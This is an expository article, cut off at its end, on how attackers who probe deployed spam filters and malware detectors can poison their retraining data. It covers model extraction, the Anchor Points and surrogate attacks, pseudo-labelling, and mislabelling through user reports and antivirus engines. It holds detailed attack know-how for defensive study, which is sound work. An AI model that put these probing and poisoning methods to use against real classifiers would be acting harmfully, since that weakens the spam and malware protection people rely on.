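# Defences against poisoning of retraining data by attackers who probe deployed classifiers

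## Classifiers retrained on the traffic they judge

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Many security products are classifiers with two classes. A spam filter, for example, separates unwanted mail from legitimate mail, and a malware detector separates harmful software from harmless software. Engineers usually build these classifiers with machine learning. They collect examples, label each one with its class, and run a training algorithm that searches for a rule linking the labels to measurable properties of the examples, called features. A spam filter's features may be as simple as the words in a message.

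The rule a classifier learns goes out of date as its inputs change. Advertisers find new phrases, software vendors ship new versions, and after some months the inputs no longer look like the training examples. This is called concept drift, which *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) defines as the change of data distributions over time. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes periodic retraining as typical in spam filtering, network intrusion detection and virus detection. The retraining pipeline is the process that collects new samples, including some from the people the classifier is meant to stop, labels them and trains the next version of the deployed classifier.

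### One turn of the loop

SpamBayes, a well-studied statistical spam filter described in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), is a simple example of the loop. The filter keeps a score for every token (a word or similar string), which is roughly the estimated probability that a message containing the token is spam. When a message arrives, the filter combines the scores of its tokens, compares the result with two thresholds, and files the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. The message then goes into a store and acquires a label. At the next training, the filter recomputes its scores from the enlarged store and uses them to judge later mail.

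Suppose a token has appeared in ten stored messages, nine of them spam, so its raw spam estimate is 0.9. Ten more messages containing it are then stored as legitimate. Nine of the twenty messages are now spam, and the estimate falls to 0.45. (SpamBayes smooths its estimates, so its figures would differ somewhat.) The estimate falls by the same amount whether or not the new labels are correct. The change improves the filter if the ten messages were real newsletters, but if they were spam that slipped through, the filter will now let more of it in.

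Barreno and colleagues assume that the defender can get true labels, for example by having people classify the messages or by watching what a sample does on a test system. That is expensive, so a pipeline that handles a large volume of mail may let a model assign some of the labels instead. A training label that a model assigns without a person or independent check is called a pseudo-label. In the simplest arrangement, the model that judged the message also labels it, so every spam message it wrongly accepts becomes a training example of legitimate mail.

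### Answers and samples

An outsider can interact with this loop at two points, the first of which is the classifier's answers to probes. A probe is a query sent to learn how the classifier behaves. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) pointed out that even a reply of "Request denied" lets an attacker map the space of acceptable inputs. Mail systems answer less directly, through a bounced message or a remote image that loads when somebody opens the mail.

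With answers alone an attacker can attempt evasion, which means getting a malicious sample classified as legitimate by the current model. A spammer alters the headers, swaps common spam words for rarer synonyms, and sees what arrives. The damage may be serious, but it has a natural limit. The model itself has not changed, and correctly labelled copies of the evading messages are what the next round of training needs in order to block them. (This fails under data nullification, where the attack samples overlap the legitimate ones so closely that the existing features cannot separate them.)

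Attackers can also influence retraining through the samples, because anyone who sends mail to a filter that trains on its mail supplies part of the training set. Poisoning means placing samples in the training data so that a later model is worse or serves the attacker. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. In the broadest version of the attack, the messages contain a large vocabulary of ordinary words. The filter trains on them as spam, the spam scores of those words rise, and legitimate mail starts to land in the spam folder.

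The attack worked even though the researchers assumed that every attack message would enter the training set correctly labelled as spam. The attacker also did not need to see the filter's output. But an attacker who can add only spam-labelled messages can block other people's mail more easily than they can get their own delivered. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2010 that getting spam through becomes easier if the attacker can also create training messages labelled as legitimate.

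When a filter is retrained on the traffic it judges, probing it can help an attacker poison it. The attacker learns from the filter's answers which messages it accepts, and if the pipeline uses the filter's verdicts as pseudo-labels, it will store those messages as legitimate. Probing also helps with timing. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who prepares for a future campaign by sending harmless messages built from the same words in a different order. They say the main obstacle is making sure that the filter retrains on those messages before the campaign begins. A spammer who can probe the filter before and after an update can check whether the verdict has changed instead of guessing, and can wait or try again if it has not.

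Repeated retraining lets an attacker poison a classifier gradually. Huang and colleagues report an experiment in which an attacker injected extra traffic into the training data of a network anomaly detector, increasing the amount each week by a fixed factor between 1.01 and 1.15. Each retraining included the previous week's injected traffic in the detector's model of normal traffic. At the faster rates (1.05 and 1.15), the share of later attacks that the detector missed rose significantly within a few weeks. Slower rates took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

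The attacker did not probe the classifier to choose the poison in either this experiment or the one on SpamBayes. The two experiments show that the sample channel is dangerous even without probing. The claim that probing makes it more dangerous rests so far on reasoning about how the loop works, though that reasoning seems strong.

### How an exploratory attack becomes a causative one

The older literature classifies attacks by whether they influence the training data, using terms that Barreno and colleagues introduced in 2006. An exploratory attack, such as evasion, leaves training alone and probes the finished classifier or exploits its mistakes. A causative attack, such as poisoning, alters the training process through influence over the training data. The same taxonomy distinguishes integrity violations, in which malicious inputs get in, from availability violations, in which so many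 errors occur that the system becomes unusable. It also separates attacks aimed at one particular input from those for which any input will serve.

The 2010 paper models the distinction as a game in which the defender picks a training procedure $H$. In the exploratory version, $H$ produces a classifier $f$ from a training set $X$, and the attacker then picks the inputs $E$ that $f$ will judge, using whatever they know about $X$ and $f$, including what probes have revealed. In the causative version, the attacker also shapes $X$, but does so before $f$ exists, so in a single round the poison cannot depend on the classifier it will corrupt.

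A retraining pipeline plays many rounds and carries the data over. Write $X_k$ for the training set in round $k$, $E_k$ for the inputs that the classifier $f_k$ judges in that round, and $L$ for whatever process attaches labels. If the pipeline keeps everything, then

$$X_{k+1} = X_k \cup L(E_k), \qquad f_{k+1} = H(X_{k+1}).$$

The attacker chose their part of $E_k$ with knowledge of $f_k$, and that part helps to determine $f_{k+1}$. They needed no access to the training data and may not have intended to poison it. Retraining turned an exploratory attack into a causative one, with poison chosen using more information than an attacker has in the single-round game. Huang and colleagues note in a footnote that an attack on training has no need to adapt when training happens once, but that this changes when the data shift and the defender has reason to retrain.

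Whether the conversion hurts the defender depends heavily on $L$. If $L$ returns true labels, the evading spam enters $X_{k+1}$ marked as spam, and retraining mostly corrects the classifier's mistakes. If $L$ is $f_k$, the next model trains on the previous model's mistakes as if they were correct labels. True labels do not protect the defender completely, since the SpamBayes attack succeeded with them.

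There is evidence that attackers poison retraining data outside the laboratory. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes adversaries who slowly alter a continuously trained model through the inputs they submit while it runs. It calls such attacks common in spam detection and network intrusion detection.

A defender could avoid this loop by not retraining, but the classifier would become less accurate over time. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a long-run study of Android malware detection, found that accuracy fell on both ordinary samples and samples altered to evade detection as the gap between training and test data widened. Retraining on a growing window of data reduced the loss of robustness but did not eliminate it. These results support retraining, but the study's attacks were evasion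 attacks, so it does not show what happens when some of the new training data are poisoned.

### What each side knows and wants

A threat model describes the attacker's motives and capabilities. Here, the attacker has black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model or its training data. Papernot and colleagues contrast this with white-box attacks, in which the adversary has some inside information about the model or its original training data. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) let the attacker see only whether each probe is accepted or rejected. They add that such attacks are hard to avoid because they rely on the same access that honest users are entitled to.

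The attacker starts with some knowledge. Security researchers conventionally assume that the training algorithm is public. Barreno and colleagues explained in 2006 that an attacker who doesn't know what kind of decision boundary to expect might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the algorithm might need only a few well-chosen ones. It is less safe to assume that the attacker knows the features. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) concluded, from tests on ten datasets, that information about the feature space is sufficient to attack a classifier of any type. In that setting, the attacker knows what the classifier could measure and has to discover which measurements affect its decisions. Some operators try to keep even the list of features secret, which Barreno and colleagues thought might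 be realistic for systems with few deployments.

The attacker supplies only part of the training data. They can write the body of an email freely but control only part of its headers, and they cannot choose its label if careful people do the labelling. These limits vary from system to system, and Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker where they are unsure, as is common in computer security.

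A filter trained on one person's mail has little data, and it learns about a new kind of attack only after that person has received it. A filter shared across many organizations adapts sooner, but anyone with access to it can test messages against it and expect the same verdict wherever else it runs.

The defender wants the classifier to be accurate now, which includes not blocking legitimate users. In the SpamBayes experiments, the mildest of the broad attacks, which used a spelling checker's word list, caused the filter to wrongly block 10% of legitimate messages. The researchers judged this enough to make the filter unusable. People who lose that much mail turn the filter off, so they also receive the spam.

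Sethi and colleagues want a classifier that is not only accurate now but also able to resist evasion, show when an attack is under way, and recover through retraining. They distinguish the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade the model, which most research on secure classifiers tries to increase, from the delay before the defender notices and repairs the damage, which research on concept drift tries to reduce. Increasing the attacker's effort can also lengthen the delay. A filter that accepts only a narrow range of messages is hard to get past, but an attack that does get past it has to look very much like legitimate mail, so it is hard to spot or to train against.

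### From 2006 to adversarial drift

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues used a network intrusion detector as their example and described their proposed defences as speculative. They suspected that continuous training would make causative attacks simpler, because an adversary would have repeated chances to influence the model as it changed. The SpamBayes attacks followed in 2008 and the game-theoretic treatment in 2010. Most of this work analysed one round at a time.

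*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) studies the sequence of rounds. According to Baqazi's lecture slides of the same title, the paper defines adversarial drift as changes designed to evade the classifier immediately or to make future evasion easier. The second kind of change could include poisoning. The slides also report an experiment on malware split into an earlier and a later period, with 60,000 malicious samples in each, and conclude that evaluations should respect the order in which samples appeared. If testers shuffle the dates, the classifier can train on attacks that happened after the ones it is tested on.

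*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) defines adversarial drift more narrowly, as drift that affects only malicious samples, depends on the deployed classifier, and always aims to subvert it. The dependence on the classifier matters most for defence. Unlike ordinary drift, adversarial drift is a response to a model the defender chose, so the choice of model gives some control over which attacks follow. Restricting the term to malicious samples is less helpful when classifiers are retrained, because a mislabelled attack sample changes what the next model classifies as legitimate. The broader sense, any change in incoming data caused by attackers adapting to the deployed classifier, covers both evasion and any poisoning that results.

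The attacks in both 2018 papers are simulated. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach* also shuffled its records to remove any natural drift, which makes the effect of the attack easier to measure but leaves open how well a defender could tell hostile change from natural drift. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied malware classifiers alongside the separate detectors that warn of drift. They found that attacks designed for the classifiers work differently against the detectors, so a defender needs to test both.

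## What repeated queries reveal about feature influence

Adversarial drift depends on the deployed classifier, so an attacker has to learn something about that classifier first. Much of what they want to learn is feature influence, or how much changing one input feature changes the classifier's decision. A spammer who knows that three words account for most of a rejection can rewrite only those three. The number of probes needed to learn this depends on how much information each response provides and on the kind of model.

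### Exact scores

Consider a logistic regression, a simple and popular classifier, with 20 features that each run from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $\beta$, and converts the total into a probability that the sample is malicious:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_{20}x_{20}+\beta)}}.$$

If the system returns this probability exactly, the attacker can reverse the conversion:

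$$\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = w_1x_1+\dots+w_{20}x_{20}+\beta.$$

Each answer is now a linear equation in 21 unknowns (20 weights and the constant), so 21 answers are enough to solve for all of them if no query repeats information from the others.

In the simplest version, the attacker starts with a sample whose features are all 0 and then sets one feature at a time to 1. Suppose the first sample scores 0.20, which is −1.39 in log-odds. With feature 7 set to 1, the score is 0.60, or 0.41 in log-odds, so the weight of feature 7 is about 1.79. With feature 8 set to 1 instead, the score is only 0.21, so its weight is about 0.06. The attacker has learned from three queries that feature 7 has roughly thirty times the influence of feature 8.

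Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used queries to copy logistic regressions that they had trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. An attacker can write all the queries in advance and send them as one batch. The number of queries needed depends on the number of features, not the size of the training set, so collecting more training data does not make the model harder to copy.

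Other models take more work to copy. For small neural networks, the same researchers used 5,410 queries on average to reach over 99.9% agreement with the original. A decision tree classifies a sample through a series of threshold tests, so its score does not vary smoothly and there are no equations to solve. The researchers instead used the confidence value to recognise which end point of the tree a sample had reached, then varied one feature at a time to find the thresholds. Copying a spam tree with 219 end points took 42,324 queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on about 13% of test messages. When the service also accepted samples with missing features, 21,808 queries gave 99.7% agreement.

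### Accept or reject only

With many filters, the attacker sees only whether a message was delivered, not its score, and so learns only which side of the decision boundary the sample is on. For the linear model above, with a cut-off at a probability of one half, the boundary is the set of points where the weighted total equals zero.

An attacker can locate the classifier's decision boundary by repeated halving. They start from an accepted sample, hold 19 of its 20 features fixed, and move the remaining one towards a value at which the classifier rejects the sample. The verdict at the midpoint shows which half of the interval contains the boundary. If the interval spans the feature's full range, seven halvings shrink it to 1/128 of that range, or about 0.8%. Repeating this for all 20 features takes about 140 queries, provided that every search line crosses the boundary, plus a few to check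 that it does.

The distances convert directly into influence. Let $m$ be the amount by which the starting sample's total falls short of zero, and let $t_i$ be the distance that feature $i$ has to move, counted as negative if it moves down. At the crossing point $w_i t_i = m$, so

$$w_i = \frac{m}{t_i}.$$

The attacker does not know $m$, but it is the same for every feature, so a feature that reaches the boundary after moving 0.1 has five times the influence of one that has to move 0.5. The attacker also does not need $m$ to predict verdicts. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same number does not move the boundary.

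These estimates have the largest relative error for the features that matter most, because those features have the shortest distances to the boundary. An error of 1/128 is about 8% of a distance of 0.1 but under 2% of a distance of 0.5. Doubling the precision takes one more query per feature. Changing a weak feature may not cross the boundary anywhere in the feature's range. The attacker then learns only that the feature cannot change the verdict alone, and has to try again from a sample closer to the boundary. A real classifier would therefore probably take more than 140 queries. That figure is close to the minimum, since a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and 20 unrelated distances at seven bits each come to 140 bits.

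The gap between the number of queries needed with scores and with labels was wider in practice. Using the line-search method that Lowd and Meek published in 2005, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with labels alone, some 50 times as many as with scores. They did better by training a copy on the first batch of answers, querying the points where the copy was least certain, and retraining it. With 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on over 99% of inputs.

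This second method worked about as well when the service converted raw inputs into features itself, a setting in which the line search fails. That setting is closer to the position of someone who writes emails or software, who may be unable to change just one feature because a single edit can change several at once.

### Explanations as answers

The number of label-only queries needed for linear models has not changed much since then. Otto and colleagues still use Lowd and Meek's result as the reference for ordinary queries. The large reductions in queries in recent work come from querying systems that explain their decisions.

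A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a sample that would reverse the classifier's decision. Otto and colleagues proved that a single explanation can reveal a linear classifier exactly if the system measures the size of a change by straight-line distance. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the suggested changes to the features are in the same proportions as their weights, and the changed sample lies on the boundary. If the system instead adds up the changes in the individual features, the shortest path may alter only the most influential one. The number of queries sufficient for exact recovery then rises to one more than the number of features, or 21 in the example above.

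Placing the suggested sample a little beyond the boundary helps the defender only slightly. The attacker then needs an ordinary query for each explanation, for a total of 2 or 42. All these results assume exact explanations and features that can take any value.

Results for other models are similar. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) lists an attack that copied a logistic regression on breast cancer data with 100 queries. The attack combined labels with the output of LIME or SHAP, two common tools for estimating how much each feature contributed to a decision. The survey also describes a method that recovers decision trees exactly, in many settings with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 tree attack. According to *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of explanation-guided copying on tabular data, that method also works on random forests (large collections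 of trees that vote). In the survey's one entry on security data, counterfactuals made both neural networks and gradient-boosted trees easier to copy than predictions alone did.

Few spam filters give senders explanations that show how to get past them, so the one-query result will rarely apply directly. But a vendor who removes scores and then adds such explanations may reveal more than before. For a filter that returns only a verdict, the older query counts still apply.

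### The Anchor Points method

An attacker who only wants accepted samples does not need to know the classifier's weights. The Anchor Points method, from *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, starts from a single accepted sample, which random guessing found in about 50 tries or fewer on average. It then probes around the samples accepted so far, searching more widely when acceptances are common and more narrowly when they are rare. The accepted probes are the anchor points, which the method alters slightly and blends in pairs to produce the attack samples.

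The reason for the blending is that a linear classifier that accepts two samples also accepts every point on the straight line between them. Otto and colleagues worked out all the verdicts an attacker can deduce from a given collection of answers without further queries, and these extend well beyond those lines. Their result holds for any collection, so an attacker can learn something even from traffic that nobody designed as a probe.

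The researchers tested Anchor Points on ten datasets, each time with 1,000 probes followed by 2,000 attack samples, and averaged over 30 runs. They measured success by the effective attack rate (EAR), the share of attack samples that a given classifier misclassifies as legitimate. Against a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places a flat boundary as far as it can from both classes, the EAR averaged 97.7%. The defender's accuracy before the attack was little guide to this: it ranged from 72% to 100%, while the EAR never fell below 93%. Three of the datasets came from security applications, and on those the EAR varied more with the defender's model:

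| Dataset | Linear SVM | Nearest neighbours | Curved-boundary SVM | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam email) | 93% | 93% | 48% | 8% | 99% |
| KDD99 (network intrusion) | 99% | 99% | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| CAPTCHA (mouse movements of people and bots) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 93% |

The method nearly failed against the Spambase decision tree, which let through only 8% of the attack samples. The paper's explanation is that the tree relied on a few of the 57 features, and probes that varied all of them at random tended to miss those few. Blending also loses its guarantee here, because the region a tree accepts can have gaps. But a random forest on the same data let through 99% of the attack samples, so the decision tree result is weak evidence that tree-based models are safe.

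The researchers also trained models on Google's cloud prediction service, which did not disclose what type of model it used. With 1,000 probes, which cost about 50 cents, Anchor Points reached an EAR of at least 99% on all three security datasets.

These rates count any accepted point in feature space as a success. The experiments did not check whether the point corresponded to an email somebody could write, or whether that email would still sell anything. The classifiers accepted large regions far from their training data, but the experiments did not show that 97.7% of real spam could be made to pass. This limitation matters less for poisoning. A poison sample has to be something the attacker can send, but it only needs to enter the training set and distort it, so it doesn't have to sell anything or infect a machine.

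Some label-only attacks aim at a particular malicious sample. They start with an accepted sample and move it step by step towards the malicious one, keeping it on the accepted side throughout. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) describes such attacks as a highly realistic threat to security systems and notes that, with enough queries, they can be as effective as attacks with full access to the model. However, its experiments used images, where small changes do not stop an input from working.

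### Keeping only the samples that many models accept

Anchor Points treats all accepted probes alike, even though some resemble legitimate samples much more than others. Suppose legitimate samples have high values on two features and the defender accepts anything that is high on either one. The defender could later block a probe that is high on only one feature by switching to the other, but a probe that is high on both would be much harder to block. The classifier accepts both kinds, so the attacker can't tell from a single response which kind of probe they have.

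Sethi and colleagues showed how an attacker could separate the two by comparing many answers. In their high-confidence variant, the attacker uses the probes and their verdicts to train an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs, each on a random half of the features. The models vote on each probe, and the attacker keeps it only if at least 45 of them agree, which is a gap of at least 0.8 between the two vote shares. In the example, a model trained on the first feature and a model trained on the second would tend to disagree about a probe that was high on only one of them, and the attacker would discard it. The attacker then alters and blends the remaining anchor points as before.

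The filtering needs no further queries because it runs on the attacker's own computer. Sethi and colleagues tested it on five datasets against a defender that also used an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs. The ordinary method already had an EAR between 92.8% and 99.6%, which left little room for improvement, and the variant raised it to 99.9% on all five. More importantly, the surviving samples match legitimate ones on more features at once, so models trained on different features are less likely to disagree about them. This makes the attack harder to detect and to train against.

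### Surrogate models and transfer

The attacker's ensemble is a surrogate model, which the attacker trains to imitate the defender's classifier. The attacker can test as many samples as they like on a surrogate without sending the defender anything.

*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks* also tested an attack that uses a surrogate model. The attack places its 1,000 probes between accepted and rejected samples, close to the boundary, and trains a linear surrogate on the classifier's responses. It then searches for attack samples by probing the surrogate instead of the defender's model. Against linear defenders, the EAR averaged 91.2%, a little lower than for Anchor Points, but the samples were more varied. In a simulation, the defender blocked everything close to earlier attack samples, which stopped 45% of the Anchor Points attack on average. On eight of the ten datasets, blocking stopped none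 of the surrogate-based attack.

The attacks could succeed without an accurate copy of the defender. On KDD99, the surrogate classified only 55% of the original data correctly, yet 93% of the attack samples passed the linear defender. In the cloud test on spam, the surrogate classified 48% correctly, about as well as guessing, and every attack sample passed. Such results probably depend more on the size of the region the defender accepts than on what the surrogate learned.

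An inaccurate surrogate did weaken the attack when the defender's boundary was complicated. Against a random forest on KDD99, the linear surrogate's samples reached an EAR of 27%, compared with 92% for Anchor Points. On the three datasets where the surrogate had done worst against a linear defender, additional probes raised its EAR to about 85%, where it levelled off after roughly 1,500.

Samples that fool a surrogate often fool the defender's classifier too, which researchers call transfer. The same paper cites experiments from 2016 in which attack samples transferred between quite different families of classifier. Transfer probably happens partly because models trained for the same task on similar data depend on similar features.

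If so, the attacker can train the surrogate without the defender's answers. A spammer could train a filter on a public collection of labelled email, find messages that it accepts, and send those, so the defender would see no probing beforehand. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Bose and colleagues, in which the attacker competes against a local surrogate until the attacker's samples fool models of that family in general, without querying the real target.

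It is less certain how well zero-query attacks work against security classifiers such as spam filters and malware detectors. A spam filter trained on an organisation's own mail may differ greatly from one trained on a public collection. Tabular models are also hard to copy without real data. *TabKD* (2026), a paper on copying such models with generated queries, attributes the difficulty to the mixture of feature types and to tree ensembles, whose outputs change in jumps and so give a generator no gradient to follow. An attacker with real public data avoids part of that problem. Zero-query attacks therefore seem plausible, but the case for them is weaker than the case for attacks that use probes.

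### The limits of defences that change only the outputs

A defence that changes only what the classifier returns can make each probe less informative. In the 20-feature example, removing the scores raises the number of queries the attacker needs from 21 to about 140. In the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, it rose from 41 to 827 or more. The increase helps if the defender counts queries, since 827 unusual queries from one sender are easier to notice than 41. Without that monitoring, the extra queries are only a minor burden for the attacker.

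The defender also can't reduce the output much further, since even a mail filter that reports nothing reveals its decision by delivering the message or not. If the defender adds randomness to the answers, the attacker can repeat a query until the pattern is clear. Retraining makes an old surrogate less accurate, but the attacker can learn the new model with about the same effort as the last one.

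*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a progression in which attackers turn to other sources of data as access to the query interface becomes restricted. Tighter limits on outputs may also have this effect. A defence that acts only on outputs cannot stop an attacker from building a surrogate model from public data. The defender first encounters that attacker when the attack sample arrives with the rest of the traffic, and may then store the sample for the next round of training.

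## How attack samples enter the training data

A sample that the classifier has classified affects the next model only if the pipeline selects it for training, and its effect then depends largely on its label. People can do the labelling, but software usually does it or helps, according to *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021). The paper bases its description of production pipelines on the platforms that Uber and Google use.

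The selection step does little to keep attack samples out, because retraining pipelines look for samples that differ from the old training data, and attack samples often do. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that methods for detecting concept drift may mistake an attacker's samples for genuinely new data and pass them on for retraining. The label is a harder obstacle for attackers, and what they must do to overcome it depends on who or what assigns it.

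### The classifier's own verdict

When the deployed classifier assigns the pseudo-labels, an attacker only needs to evade it to poison the retraining data, because it labels the samples it accepts as legitimate. A method like Anchor Points, which finds many such samples, can therefore poison the data on a large scale.

Some filters restrict which messages they learn from. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, gives each message points under many rules and also contains a Bayesian learner, which judges messages by the words in them. The filter can train this learner automatically, but by default it learns a message as legitimate only if the message scores below 0.1 points, and as spam only if it scores above 12. A message that only just passes the filter falls between these thresholds and leaves the training data unchanged, so an attacker has to do more than get a message delivered.

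SpamAssassin also ignores the Bayesian learner's own points when it decides what to learn, so the learner does not label its own training data. The attacker therefore only has to satisfy the other rules, and a message can enter the training data as legitimate even when the learner has strong evidence that it is spam. An optional setting restricts training to messages whose label contradicts the learner's verdict. That slows the growth of the database but would not keep out poison, because a message that corrupts the learner usually has such a label.

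### What it is worth to know the right word

A small example shows how much damage a wrong label does, and how much more an attacker can do after probing. Suppose a filter has trained on 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages, and a certain word appears in 50 of the legitimate ones and 600 of the spam. A simple Bayesian filter measures the evidence from the word as the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares:

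$$\ln\frac{600/1000}{50/1000} = \ln 12 \approx 2.48.$$

The filter adds up these log ratios for the words in a message, and a higher total makes spam more likely.

Suppose an attacker planning a campaign that needs this word sends 100 messages containing it. The rest of each message is innocent enough for the filter to accept it and pseudo-label it legitimate. The word now appears in 150 of the 1,100 messages labelled legitimate, so its log ratio falls to 1.48, and it multiplies the odds of spam by 4.4 instead of 12. If a person had correctly labelled the same 100 messages as spam, the log ratio would have risen slightly.

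| | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 50 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 2.48 |
| 100 attack messages with the word, pseudo-labelled legitimate | 150 of 1,100 | 600 of 1,000 | 1.48 |
| The same 100 messages, correctly labelled spam | 50 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,100 | 2.54 |
| 100 attack messages spread over 20 words, pseudo-labelled legitimate | 55 of 1,100 | 600 of 1,000 | 2.48 |

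The last row describes an attacker who has not probed the filter. Their planned messages contain 20 suspicious words, all with the counts given above, but the filter scores only one of them and the attacker doesn't know which. They spread the 100 messages over all 20 words, one word per message, so only five messages contain the word the filter scores. That word now appears in 55 of 1,100 legitimate messages, which is still 5%, so its log ratio does not change.

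Sending more messages of this kind would not change the ratio, because one attack message in 20 would contain the word, the same share as in legitimate mail. The exact match is a coincidence of this example, but in general attack messages lower a word's score only if they contain it more often than legitimate mail does. With ten candidate words instead of 20, the log ratio would fall only to 2.40. An attacker who has learned the word's feature influence from probes lowers it to 1.48 with the same 100 messages.

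The attacker could avoid guessing which word the filter scores by putting all 20 in every message. Each word would then fall to 1.48. But if the words occur independently, a legitimate message contains one of the 20 on average, so a message with all of them is easy to notice. If the filter scored all 20, such a message would also start with a total of almost 50, and the attacker would need as much evidence in the other direction to get it accepted. The broad attack on SpamBayes by Nelson and colleagues did not have this second problem, because it needed the filter to learn its messages as spam.

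### Reports from users

Mail services also take labels from their users, who can mark a message as spam or not spam. An attacker who controls a mailbox can report their own spam as legitimate, which produces a wrong label even if the filter caught the message. Probing helps a little, since it shows which messages need such reports, but the attacker's main difficulty is getting enough accounts to outweigh the honest users.

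Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from compromised accounts. The wrong labels let the spammers' IP addresses keep sending for longer. The researchers clustered the voting data and identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

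Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) reports at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as not spam. It gives no figure for how far any attempt skewed the filter, so the attempts are better evidence that attackers try this than that it works against a large provider. It also describes attackers who do the opposite and report a competitor's legitimate content as abusive.

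### Verdicts from outside detectors

Makers of malware detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that these companies get many of the files from sharing platforms to which anyone can submit. The platforms label each file by running antivirus engines from different companies on it. Attackers do not control those engines, so to get a file mislabelled they have to mislead enough of them, or one that the others copy.

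Antivirus companies once copied one another's detections often enough for a German computer magazine to demonstrate it. Kalkuhl (2010), an analyst at the antivirus company Kaspersky, wrote that the magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that scans each file with many companies' products. Some months later, more than 20 scanners detected the file as malicious. A Kaspersky presentation from January 2010 said that as many as 14 companies had declared ten harmless files dangerous within a week and a half, according to a Reuters report cited by Krebs on Security (2015). Kalkuhl blamed the testing labs, whose methods made a company look bad if it didn't flag a file that its competitors flagged.

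Kaspersky's criticism of its competitors has some support from outside the company. In a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl and an analyst from the rival company ESET called the spread of false detections between companies a major issue. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test August 2010* (2010) also mentions shared industry data that listed many clean files as widespread malware. The lab suspected poisoning but had not yet investigated whether anybody had added the files deliberately.

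In the magazine's experiment, a cooperative company planted the first false detection, but an outside attacker has to provoke one, as somebody did to Microsoft in March 2013. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that on 6 March the company's automated systems took in hundreds of clean files that an attacker had altered to contain fragments of antivirus companies' detection patterns. The next day, the systems issued three incorrect detections, one of them for a Brother printer installer. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours, but they had affected hundreds of thousands of customers.

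In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Microsoft researchers Batchelder and Jia (2013) describe the incident as part of a longer campaign. They counted about 300 crafted clean files between 6 March and 12 April, and about 2,000 crafted junk files from 29 April onwards. Many companies shared these files with each other and added detections for them, and two crafted files reached the test set of AV-Test, an independent testing lab. The researchers believed that the attacker was probing the automation for weaknesses, including which companies' verdicts it relied on. They explained that the industry had automated the work because there was so much malware and each piece circulated only briefly.

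The Microsoft case is good evidence that real attackers combine probing with poisoning. It is weaker evidence about retrained classifiers, because the automation produced signatures (patterns that identify known files) and the damage came from false alarms, not missed malware. Microsoft also only inferred the attacker's purpose.

Requiring many engines to agree can protect a pipeline from copied errors. In EMBER, a public dataset of Windows files often used to train malware classifiers, a file counts as malicious only if at least 40 engines on VirusTotal flagged it, so 14 or 20 copied detections would not be enough. However, this strictness may help an attacker who wants malware labelled as legitimate. If a pipeline treats files with few detections as legitimate, it will mislabel new malware that most engines miss.

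### Altered malware with wrong labels

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, measured how such errors affect the next classifier. They first used five automatic tools to alter Windows malware so that classifiers would accept it. This produced 44,347 altered files from a collection sorted by malware family and 33,596 from one sorted by type (trojan, spyware and so on). Of the files that a classifier trained on EMBER had originally detected, 98.4% in the family collection and 92.2% in the type collection evaded it after being altered.

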